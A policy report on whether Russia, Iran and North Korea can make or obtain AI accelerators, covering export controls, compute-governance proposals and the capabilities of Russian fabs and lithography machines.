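# AI accelerators in Russia, Iran and North Korea: what they can make, what they obtain, and what it means for chip governance

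## How AI accelerators are made and who may buy them

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic behind AI models. Companies connect thousands of them in data centres to train new models and run finished ones for users. Very few firms can make the best accelerators, and most of them are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The United States takes advantage of this concentration by using export rules to control who may buy the chips, including many made abroad. Those rules bar sales to Russia, Iran and North Korea.

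### From design to data centre

An ordinary computer runs on a central processing unit, or CPU, which has a modest number of powerful cores and works quickly through long chains of varied instructions. A neural network instead needs the same multiplications and additions over very large tables of numbers, and most of these operations can happen at the same time. An accelerator therefore gives most of its area to thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Nvidia's accelerators are still called graphics processing units, or GPUs, because they descend from chips that drew images on screens. The distinction between CPUs and accelerators matters particularly for Russia, whose designers are best known for CPUs.

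The first step in making an AI accelerator is designing it. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei each design their own, and most of them own no factory. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Huawei accounted for about 6% of the chips in 2025.

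The designer then sends its blueprint to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading accelerators. Its factories, or fabs, build the circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A lithography machine projects each layer's pattern onto the wafer with light, other tools etch the pattern and deposit new material, and the cycle repeats many times. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV lithography machines. A fab without EUV can still make fairly fine patterns with older tools. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes an argument that substitutes could produce high-end chips, though significantly less efficiently.

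Engineers describe each generation of chipmaking technology by its process node, a label in nanometres (nm). The label once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip but no longer matches any physical dimension. A smaller number still means a more advanced process, which fits more transistors in the same area and uses less electricity for each operation. Sastry and colleagues count chips made at 7 nm or below as high-end. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 accelerator that others are commonly compared with, is made on a TSMC process of the 5 nm generation. A designer limited to an older node can try to compensate by using more silicon and more power, but this raises the cost.

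Wafer size is separate from the node. Leading fabs use wafers 300 mm across, which have 2.25 times the area of the 200 mm wafers used in many older fabs. Fabs state their capacity in wafers per month, so a comparison that ignores diameter can be off by more than a factor of two. A plant that processes 10,000 wafers of 200 mm each month handles about as much silicon as one that processes 4,400 of 300 mm.

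Besides a processor, an accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, because its arithmetic units sit idle unless data reaches them fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most HBM. They ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor in a single package. Epoch AI calls HBM the most expensive component of an AI chip and perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. A country with a capable fab would still need to obtain HBM and find a plant that could package it with the processor.

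The finished packages go into servers, usually several to a machine, and fast network links join the servers into a cluster. A single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a large cluster also needs substantial power and cooling. Frontier projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. A smuggled shipment of a few dozen servers may be valuable to a university or an army, but it is far too small for a frontier project.

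Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. One H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, and a chip with a quarter of that speed counts as 0.25. The conversion ignores memory and networking, so it overstates the performance of chips that are strong in arithmetic but weak in those areas. But it lets analysts compare chips obtained through very different channels. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the computing power in the country.

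### Why governments reach for the chips

Chip governance means using control over AI chips to limit or verify what AI anyone builds and runs. Sastry and colleagues, who use the wider term compute governance, contrast chips, which are physical objects, with data, algorithms and finished models, which people can copy and send anywhere. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, a seller can refuse to hand chips over, and an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Several critical steps in the supply chain also have only a few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues conclude from these properties that a government could use chips to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules against those who break them.

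The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold, placing extra duties on the developer of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A single H100 would need over 300 years to perform that many at its full theoretical speed. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days, or roughly a month at the efficiency of real training runs. To exceed the threshold in a reasonable time, a developer therefore needs a cluster too large to buy or power unnoticed, at least in a country open to outside scrutiny. Sastry and colleagues concede that specialised military AI may pose major risks while needing little computing power, and that controls on large clusters will not catch it.

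Some proposals go further and put the control inside the chip. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of the chip or its firmware that reports or limits where and how someone uses it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms of chip control, from administrative measures such as export rules to circuits on the chip itself, by purpose and readiness. Location checking is among the most developed on-chip ideas. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than 150 km from the server. Other designs would count the operations a chip performs or require a licence that must be renewed. Under one licensing scheme, an accelerator whose licence had expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance.

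Ansari considers software location checks feasible in the near term because they need engineering but no new science. Hardware metering and off-switches still need research. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough of the world's chips had them. Determined states might also be able to defeat such mechanisms.

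These measures cover only chips whose makers agree to build in the mechanisms or report to the registry, so they depend on production being concentrated among a few makers. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below 14 nm, so agreement among a few governments and companies could cover most of the supply. A new fab outside that agreement would weaken it in proportion to what the fab could produce. Ansari thinks the period in which concentration makes such governance possible is already narrowing, on about the same timescale as the research the mechanisms require.

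### How the three states lost access

Iran's exclusion long predates modern accelerators. A 2003 regulation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, already describes a Treasury Department embargo and refers to an executive order of May 1995. Since January 2007, BIS has also required a licence for virtually everything sent to North Korea except food and medicine. Neither country had an open commercial relationship with the leading foundries that later controls could end.

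Russia's semiconductor industry had fallen behind before the Soviet Union broke up, and the break-up left important plants and design centres in Ukraine and Belarus. Some Russian fabs survived, but Russian designers had their advanced chips made abroad. Urusov (2023), in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*, describes the two companies that designed processors for both personal computers and servers: MCST, which had its own Elbrus architecture, and Baikal Electronics, which licensed designs from the British firm Arm. TSMC made almost all of their processors, on a 28 nm process. Baikal had also chosen a 16 nm process in Taiwan for a server chip that never reached mass production.

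On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Biden announced what Fortune (2022) called a complete embargo on semiconductor sales to Russia. The embargo applied to Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which lets the US control a product made abroad if US technology, software or equipment played a specified part in making it. Almost no advanced fab can work without US equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) added a stricter version of the rule for Russian military end users, under which every licence application would be denied. It exempted countries that had committed to similar controls.

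TSMC complied within days. On 28 February, Taiwan's public broadcaster, PTS, reported in *TSMC to Comply with Export Control Rules on Russia* that the company had confirmed an end to chip supplies to Russia. TSMC also suspended sales to third parties known to supply Russia, according to a Washington Post report cited in AppleInsider's *TSMC, Intel, AMD halt shipments to Russia as part of US sanctions*. The stoppage threatened Russian designers besides MCST and Baikal, including Module, which was named in ITPro's *AMD, Intel and TSMC reportedly block chip sales to Russia*.

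In June 2022 Taiwan set its own limits. According to Urusov, it banned exports to Russia of chips that run faster than 25 MHz, have more than 144 pins, or have an arithmetic unit at least 32 bits wide. Personal computers passed 25 MHz around 1990, so the limits covered practically every modern processor. Britain's sanctions on Baikal in May 2022 left the company's existing Arm licences in place but ruled out the new ones it needed for its next generation of chips. Russian designers also could not simply take their files to another foundry, because each foundry has its own design rules. Urusov judged that moving a chip away from TSMC is only marginally easier than developing a new one. In July 2023 he predicted that Chinese foundries would also refuse to supply Russia for fear of US penalties, after the US commerce secretary had threatened to all but shut down the Chinese foundry SMIC if it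 did so. Much of Russia's position since then depends on how far that forecast has held.

### The US rules in late 2026

Advanced accelerators are on the Commerce Control List, the US list of sensitive goods. As of July 2026, eCFR's *§ 746.8 Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* requires a licence to supply Russia with any item on that list, and the foreign direct product rules extend the requirement to foreign-made goods. Officials deny applications by default but may review some individually, such as those for humanitarian goods or supplies to the Russian subsidiaries of US and allied companies. A stricter rule requires them to refuse every application for the military end users it covers.

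Two US agencies restrict exports to Iran. The Treasury Department runs a comprehensive trade and investment embargo, and the Commerce Department adds its own licence requirements under eCFR's *§ 746.7 Iran*, including a foreign direct product rule specific to Iran. No licence exceptions apply. Commerce considers humanitarian and civil aircraft safety requests case by case and generally denies the rest. An exporter with Treasury's permission usually doesn't need a separate licence from Commerce, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Iran export controls*.

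North Korea faces the broadest licence requirement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *North Korea export controls*, an exporter needs a licence for anything under the agency's jurisdiction except basic food and medicine. The policy on granting licences is worded slightly more loosely than the one for Iran. Officials generally deny licences for luxury goods, arms, items useful to weapons programmes and certain other goods on the control list, and review the rest case by case. Treasury sanctions also apply.

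These rules depend on where the goods are going, but others depend on who is buying them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* places Russia, Iran and North Korea, together with China, in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced accelerators to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these countries, so a Russian firm does not avoid this requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in a third country.

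Until recently such a firm could rent computing power more easily than it could buy chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply accelerators to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies from Group D:5. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries through which chips might leak, and leaves the sections on Russia, Iran and North Korea unchanged. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November and the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its arithmetic. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch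 calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training continuously at realistic efficiency, a developer with 750 H100s would need about a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. This control does not cover smaller rentals, though other sanctions may forbid them.

Whether Russia, Iran and North Korea can make useful AI accelerators or only buy them affects how far those chips can be governed. US authorities can punish a seller or foundry that does business elsewhere, but they have much less hold over a fab inside Russia that sells only to Russian customers. If such a fab could make useful accelerators, its chips would not be listed in any registry and could not be switched off through a licence. If it cannot, then every accelerator in use in the three countries was made abroad, and the people who make and sell those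 chips still have some control over where they go.

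## Four views on whether these states matter to chip governance

Analysts of Russia study what the country can build, buy and use in war, and they address its position directly. Researchers who design agreements on AI chips study how inspectors could monitor the whole supply. They usually have the United States and China in mind, and only imply a view on Russia, Iran and North Korea. Between them, the two groups support four views: the three states matter only as buyers, they are a danger in their own right, sanctions will make them self-sufficient, and large-scale computing power is the wrong thing to measure.

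### They matter only as buyers

One view is that Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot make accelerators and could not secretly build a factory for them, so whoever governs Western and Chinese chips also governs theirs. An agreement among the United States, China and the few other governments with advanced fabs would then be enough, and adding Russia would make little difference.

The premise about production comes from analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Feldstein and Brauer (2024), in *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls*, estimate that Russian factories can make 65 nm chips, which puts them about fifteen years behind the United States. Urusov thought Russian plants could make microcontrollers and specialised processors for the military and industry, but not replacements for Intel and AMD server processors.

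The premise about secrecy comes from Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assume a cheating state with first-rate intelligence services and billions of dollars to spend, and still judge that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult". They think inspectors could probably prevent covert production for years by watching the few existing fabs and tracking the EUV machines that a new fab would need. They ask how the United States and China could check on each other, but Iran or North Korea would find covert production even harder than a superpower would.

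They also explain why an agreement has to catch chips at the factory. Once a state has 5,000 accelerators, it could probably hide the cluster, which needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

Other designers of agreements share this view, with conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, calls the supply chain "hard to clandestinely replicate" but notes that China already has an emerging one of its own. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, agree that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier chips today because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to change if dangerous AI comes to need much less computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the possibility of a new way to make AI chips without massive fabs, but treats it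 as speculative and unlikely in the near term.

All of this concerns secret factories, but Russia's fabs are not secret. Satellites could see a Russian plant operating outside an agreement, but stopping it would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme halts production at any fab that inspectors cannot track, but they assess only whether this is technically feasible and leave sovereignty aside. Sovereignty is most of the problem when a nuclear-armed state has not signed. The argument therefore holds only if Russia cannot make useful accelerators at all, openly or in secret.

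Even a state that only buys its chips can be hard to govern. Feldstein and Brauer found that Russia obtained 98% of its restricted components through third countries, and that its imports of transistors and microprocessors had returned to prewar levels after a steep drop in 2022. Accelerators are scarcer and more expensive than these parts. Russians can get them through intermediaries, but a source in touch with Russian AI experts says in To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy* that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale". Allen Maggard of C4ADS, a security research group in Washington, thinks that Russia's defence industry can still afford Western chips for individual weapons but that its civilian technology companies cannot, which leaves China as the most economical supplier (Tom's Hardware, *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*). If he is right, an agreement to govern Russia's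 chips would depend above all on Beijing.

*Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without discussing chip production. Kiselev starts from a 2016 remark by Loren Graham, a professor at MIT, that Russia wanted "the milk without the cow". Graham meant that Russians had often developed new technologies but had always failed to commercialise them, because property rights were weak, courts were not independent and politics was not competitive. Kiselev sees little change since. Research spending as a share of GDP has barely moved since 2010, and the most successful Russian technology businesses now operate abroad. One of them, Nebius, set up in the Netherlands by the founder of the Russian search company Yandex, has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. GigaChat, the AI model of the state-controlled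 bank Sber, remains a niche product used mainly by the Russian state sector.

Kiselev's argument is persuasive for companies that have to attract investors and customers, but less so for state programmes that need neither. The Soviet Union and North Korea both built nuclear weapons without independent courts or secure property rights. His argument is more relevant to whether Russia will lead in AI than to whether a state-funded fab could make a few thousand mediocre accelerators.

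### They are a proliferation risk

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that rival superpowers can deter each other from a reckless bid for dominance through AI, because each could sabotage the other's projects. But "rogue actors" may not weigh the consequences as deterrence requires, so governments must limit what they can do. Keeping chips from them would limit them substantially, because a model's performance depends heavily on the computing power behind it.

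Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue actors as "terrorist groups and small pariah states", without naming any country. North Korea easily fits that definition, and Iran arguably does. Russia is large, nuclear-armed and long accustomed to deterrence, so it seems to belong with the states that Hendrycks and colleagues would deter.

The comparison with uranium has much to support it. Enriched uranium and accelerators are both physical goods that are hard to produce, and quantity matters for both, since more fissile material makes a larger explosion and more computing power makes a more capable model. Hendrycks and colleagues propose requiring sellers to apply for licences that identify each chip and its recipient, sending officers to check that the chips are where the owner says, and using firmware to disable a chip that crosses a forbidden border.

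Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments coordinate nuclear export controls, covers goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stay at the frontier by stockpiling them and has to keep buying.

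The comparison is weaker in other respects. Physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging in the case of North Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that a country could do the same with chips by joining an agreement, building up a supply chain and then leaving.

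Belfield worries less about rogue actors than about countries with lax AI rules. If the main AI powers required risk assessments and outside tests before a company trained or released a frontier model, a country that required neither could offer itself as what he calls a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Unsafe models from the haven could harm everyone, and its lax rules would put companies elsewhere at a disadvantage, so other states would have good reason to refuse it chips. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would sell large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to countries that complied with the safeguards of an international AI agency.

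That threat matters to countries that import many chips, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It adds little against Russia, Iran and North Korea, which already cannot buy advanced accelerators legally from the United States or its allies. To become compute havens, they would need to get chips from smugglers, a fab of their own, or China, which Belfield expects to stay outside the agency. He concedes that his agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic supply chains and research into AI that needs less computing power. In 2024 he described smuggling as relatively small and self-sufficiency as years if not decades away. Epoch AI's estimates of what smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025 suggest that smuggling is no longer relatively small, at least for China.

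### Sanctions will make them self-sufficient

On 26 November 2026 President Putin told an AI conference in Moscow that Russia must not again be in a situation where someone presses a "button" and everything stops working, according to TASS's *President Putin's key statements at AI Journey conference*. The case for self-sufficiency starts from the experience of 2022, when foreign suppliers cut Russia off. A government that has learned this can happen will pay for domestic production even if imports would be cheaper. Sanctions also provide the customers, because local buyers can no longer easily choose a better foreign product. On this view, a country with enough money, engineers and time builds an industry that outsiders cannot switch off, and export controls destroy the leverage they were meant to use.

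In September 2025, Russian industry leaders said their country was only about six months behind its global competitors and hoped to close the gap through domestic innovation and partnerships with China and other BRICS countries, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). www1.ru's *Has Russia Lost in Microelectronics?* (2026) reports that the government has announced a trillion-rouble company to make chips, from raw materials to finished processors. REGNUM's *Наш ценностный код. Путин дал указания по развитию ИИ в России*, a Russian account of Putin's November speech, says that Russia is one of the few countries with its own AI models and that its specialists train them on domestic computing power.

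"Domestic" is ambiguous, because a Moscow data centre full of Nvidia chips would fit REGNUM's phrase. The Russian company Delta Computers sells a server that holds up to 20 Nvidia H200 accelerators and markets it as the country's most powerful AI platform. "Unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips," its founder said in 2025 (quoted in Sokolov, *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*). The founder describes the company's own contribution as the design of the server.

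Russia's new AI law, which took effect in September 2026, makes technological independence a national goal but also leaves room for foreign chips. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, a model counts as "sovereign" if a Russian developer controls it throughout its life and can fully reproduce it, if it runs in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia, and if it passes a check against Russian law and "traditional" values. None of these conditions concerns who made the chips. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that the drive for sovereignty has shifted Russia's dependence from the United States to China.

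China's progress makes the argument plausible, and Tom's Hardware suggests that Western policy may have helped create the Sino-Russian trading bloc it set out to prevent. But Mishel Kondi, another C4ADS analyst, points out in the same article that Beijing announced its Made in China 2025 programme in 2015, before the export controls, and she thinks it would be a mistake to read China's strategy as a response to them. Even www1.ru, which says China may meet its own demand for AI chips by 2028, says Russia is at the initial stage of replacing imports.

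Kiselev writes that sanctions gave Iranian technology companies an opening in the 2010s, and that Iran soon had its own versions of Amazon and Uber. Members of the elite then seized the businesses, and many entrepreneurs gave up. These companies needed programmers and customers, but a chip industry also needs lithography machines, spare parts and pure materials. Urusov notes that US restrictions on the Russian chipmaker Angstrem made its equipment much harder to service as early as 2016. Sanctions give Moscow and Tehran a reason to want their own accelerators, but the same sanctions block the supply of tools and materials, and it is unclear where else they would get them.

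### Large-scale computing power is the wrong measure

A state at war may gain more from using AI in weapons, surveillance and hacking than from frontier models, and some of these uses need only a few chips. Controls on large clusters could therefore work perfectly and still fail to prevent what these states do with AI. Sastry and colleagues concede this limit for military systems.

The best evidence for this comes from Russian drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) finds that Russia is not competing for frontier AI. Its developers adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Llama from the United States and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. Russia's national AI strategy aims to raise computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop, or 10^18 operations a second, by 2030. That target equals about 1,000 H100s if the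 strategy counts in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 15,000 to 30,000 if it counts in the 64-bit arithmetic usual for scientific supercomputers. Even the higher figure would be small compared with the largest frontier projects.

Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2U attack drones found no equipment for an operator to control them, but found enough computing hardware to recognise and choose targets. In one reported case in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Sokolov identifies the V2U's computer as an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module that draws a few tens of watts, far less than a data-centre accelerator.

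Other weapons can use even simpler chips. Feldstein and Brauer report that the kind of chips found in microwave ovens are often good enough for Russian cruise missiles and tanks. Russian manufacturers cannot easily get military-grade chips that withstand heat, so they use ordinary ones and add heat sinks and insulation.

Putin now says something similar. In 2017 he said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In his November 2026 speech, TASS reports, he said that having even the latest generation of AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. He also discussed the rising cost of the most advanced models and doubted that they would pay for themselves, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). Putin has an obvious reason to play down such models, since Russia cannot easily get the chips for them, and in the same speech he promised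 to keep developing Russian ones.

Bondar, Sokolov, and Feldstein and Brauer all write about Russia, chiefly about drones and missiles. Applying their case to Iranian surveillance or North Korean hacking is an inference, and it is weakest for hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues fear AI that could help rogue actors attack critical infrastructure or engineer biological weapons. The models most capable of such work have been trained on very large clusters, but a state that downloads or steals one needs only enough chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to secure trained models as well as chips.

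Foreign chips matter even for small-scale uses. Bondar examined 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems and traced more than half of them, including 57% of the processors, to companies headquartered in the United States. Less than 9% came from China. Russia's autonomous weapons therefore depend on foreign suppliers, but the parts are also used in ordinary commercial products. Feldstein and Brauer call such parts "omni-use" and consider export controls poorly suited to them.

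### Where the views part

A government could accept something from each position. Where they conflict, the answer depends mostly on five questions of fact.

1. **What can the fabs make?** If no fab in the three countries can produce a working accelerator in useful numbers, they are only buyers. If Russia could make even poor ones by the thousand, an agreement would have a gap that only Russia could close.

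2. **What will foreign foundries make for them?** A Russian accelerator from a Chinese foundry would be Russian in design, but Beijing could stop its production. Such chips would strengthen Russia's position without making it self-sufficient.

3. **How much do smugglers bring in?** A few hundred accelerators could serve a laboratory or a weapons programme. Tens of thousands would give substance to the fear of proliferation, and would show that control over the makers does not amount to control over the buyers.

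4. **How much will China sell?** If Beijing sells freely, US controls affect the price and quality of what Russia gets more than whether it gets anything. If China keeps its best chips for its own companies, Russia has to rely on smugglers and its own fabs.

5. **How little computing power is enough to matter?** The lower the amount, the more a weak fab or a small smuggled shipment counts. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as it falls, inspectors will lose the ability to find hidden data centres before hidden fabs become practical. In that case the accelerators these states already hold would become a problem sooner than anything their factories might make.

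## What Russian chip factories can make

The most advanced process in series production at any Russian fab is 90 nm, roughly what leading manufacturers reached in 2003. TSMC makes the H100 on a process about eight generations newer. The most important Russian plants belong to Mikron, NM-Tech and Angstrem, all in Zelenograd, just outside Moscow. All three companies depend heavily on the state, and the government is merging them into a single company that it hopes will reach 14 nm by 2036.

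### The plants in Zelenograd

Mikron is Russia's largest chipmaker, with more than half of the market, according to CNews' *Чипмейкер №1 заложил недвижимость и оборудование* (2026). CNews is a Russian technology news site that has obtained many of the industry's unpublished plans. Mikron uses 200 mm wafers and makes more than 800 types of chip, including parts for bank cards, passports and cars. It claims on its website to be the only company in Russia with series production down to 90 nm, according to CNews' *Российский «чипмейкер №1» развернул производственную линию на постороннем заводе из-за повышенного спроса* (2025).

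Feldstein and Brauer put Russia's limit at 65 nm, and the trade news site Evertiq also credits Mikron and Angstrem with that node. But in July 2024 the Russian government had only just approved a plan for Mikron to begin mass production at 65 nm by 2028, according to www1.ru's *«Микрон» может начать производство микрочипов топологии 65 нм* (2024). Russian engineers may be able to make some 65 nm chips, but no Russian fab appears to sell them in quantity.

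Mikron made a loss in 2025. It has pledged much of its property and equipment against loans of more than 11.6 billion roubles, about $160 million, most of which went to refinance older debt. An executive at another Russian chip company told CNews that no company in the industry is profitable and that all of them depend on defence orders or subsidies. Sberbank controls 49.8% of Mikron's parent group, Element, after buying out the conglomerate Sistema's stake.

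NM-Tech, which is owned by the state development bank VEB.RF, has disclosed little about its projects since 2022. In August 2026 it told CNews that it had mastered 250 and 130 nm production at Fab-200, its plant for 200 mm wafers, and was still developing 90 nm. It expects to reach full capacity in 2028. The figure for full capacity in a draft national programme is 15,000 wafers a month. Mikron has been installing a 180 nm line in the same building since 2025 because it lacks room for its own orders.

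NM-Tech had spent 118 billion roubles on Fab-200 by July 2025, but the company's 2024 revenue was only 649 million roubles, mostly from development contracts. It must repay a 116.4 billion rouble credit line from VEB.RF by the end of 2027, before the plant reaches full capacity, though the bank owns NM-Tech and can extend the deadline.

Fab-200 began as a failed project by Angstrem-T, a company linked to Angstrem. In 2008 VEB agreed to lend Angstrem-T 815 million euros for a fab that would make chips at 110 to 130 nm. Angstrem-T bought some of its equipment second-hand from the American chipmaker AMD, but never completed the plant and went bankrupt. NM-Tech acquired the site between 2020 and 2022. The finest process it has mastered there is still 130 nm, eighteen years after the loan agreement.

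Angstrem had guaranteed the loan and still carries a debt of 236.3 billion roubles, more than 57 times its 2025 revenue. Its profit from sales fell 98% that year, to 16.5 million roubles, and it made a net loss of 206.8 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse*. (Despite the headline, Mikron is larger.) A court-approved rescue plan gives the company 18 months to close unprofitable lines and sell assets. CNews' *Прибыль «Ангстрема» от продаж чипов рухнула на 98%* (2026) adds that a court postponed one payment of 17.8 billion roubles for three years after hearing that forced collection would disrupt defence orders. The state will probably keep Angstrem open despite its finances, but the company cannot pay for a new generation of equipment in this condition.

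The best available figure for Russia's total output comes from Konstantin Lapotko, a project manager at the holding company SNDGLOBAL. He told CNews in August 2026 that Russian customers need about 30,000 200 mm wafers a month at 90 nm and coarser, while existing plants process about 8,000. Those 8,000 wafers have the same total area as about 3,600 300 mm wafers. Even if NM-Tech added its full 15,000 wafers a month in 2028, the total would be 7,000 short of current demand. This is one person's estimate, and he does not say what price the demand figure assumes. If he is roughly right, making accelerators in these plants would mean taking wafers away from microcontrollers, power chips and military parts that are already scarce.

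NM-Tech is also building Fab-300, a plant for 300 mm wafers and 28 nm chips. In August 2026 it secured a new loan with hundreds of machines that had all been pledged once before. Industry sources told CNews that the money was probably for Fab-300. The list of collateral, a rare view of the equipment in a Russian fab, includes lithography machines from ASML's old PAS 5500 series, etching and metal-coating machines from Applied Materials of the United States, and coating equipment from Tokyo Electron of Japan.

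### How lithography limits a fab

To print one layer of a chip, a fab first coats the wafer with photoresist, a film that changes chemically where light strikes it. The lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and a lens projects a reduced image onto a small area of the wafer. The machine then moves the wafer and repeats the exposure until it has covered the whole surface. A chemical bath washes away part of the resist and uncovers the areas that other tools will work on. A chip needs dozens of these rounds, and each pattern must line up with the one below to within a fraction of the smallest feature's size.

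The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

*k* × *wavelength* / *NA*

where *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* depends on the mask, the resist and the skill of the engineers. With light of 193 nm, an *NA* of 0.75 and a *k* of 0.5, the result is about 130 nm. A toolmaker can therefore shorten the wavelength or build a wider lens, and a fab can refine its process. It can also split one dense pattern between two exposures, which takes longer and demands better alignment.

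According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool*, ASML's lithography machines used mercury lamps at 365 nm for the 350 nm node, then krypton fluoride lasers at 248 nm from the 250 nm node and argon fluoride lasers at 193 nm from the 130 nm node. Foreign fabs still use 193 nm light for 28 nm chips, with a film of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the numerical aperture. A country that can build a 193 nm laser therefore has the right light source for 28 nm chips, but it still needs far better lenses and much finer control over the wafer's position.

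### Russia's own lithography machines

The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC) and the Belarusian firm Planar finished Russia's first modern lithography machine in 2025. It prints 350 nm features on 200 mm wafers, using a solid-state laser where ASML used a mercury lamp. Intel made its Pentium Pro at this node in the mid-1990s. Since Mikron and Angstrem work at 250 nm or finer, Tom's Hardware expects them to use the machine only for layers that need little precision. CNews reports that one machine has gone to a company in the Element group. *В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов* (Dexter, 2026) covers plans for a new Russian fab. A later article by Dexter reported that the first series-production machine would reach its buyer in December 2026.

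ZNTC's next lithography machine is for 130 nm. The company completed the third stage of development on 7 August 2026, five months late, with a working prototype and two Russian-made 193 nm lasers. The Ministry of Industry and Trade has budgeted 5.7 billion roubles for the project. ZNTC's director, Anatoly Kovalev, told CNews that the machine had not yet undergone preliminary tests and that he hoped to sign contracts for series deliveries in 2027. In late September the industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, still described the work as moving towards completion, according to РИА Новости's *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (2026).

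Lapotko estimates that Russian fabs have 25 to 40 foreign machines of this class and will need 15 to 25 new ones by the early 2030s. ZNTC has promised a price of $6 million and a speed of 100 to 140 wafers an hour. If the production model achieves that, it could replace worn-out ASML machines and keep the fabs running at their present level without smuggled replacements, but it would not move them to a finer node.

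A 90 nm machine is further off. Vasily Shpak, the deputy industry minister, said in March 2026 that work on one would begin that year, and CNews' *В 2026 году Россия начнет работать над следующим поколением литографа* (2026) suggests it may take about four years and hundreds of millions of dollars. Alexei Boiko, an independent expert, thinks fabs could meanwhile make 90 nm chips on the 130 nm machine by exposing each pattern twice. Optics are a more serious obstacle. A Russian chipmaker told CNews that nobody in the country can process the quartz needed for the lenses, and in 2025 the ministry cancelled tenders for producing calcium fluoride crystals, which are used in the lasers' optics.

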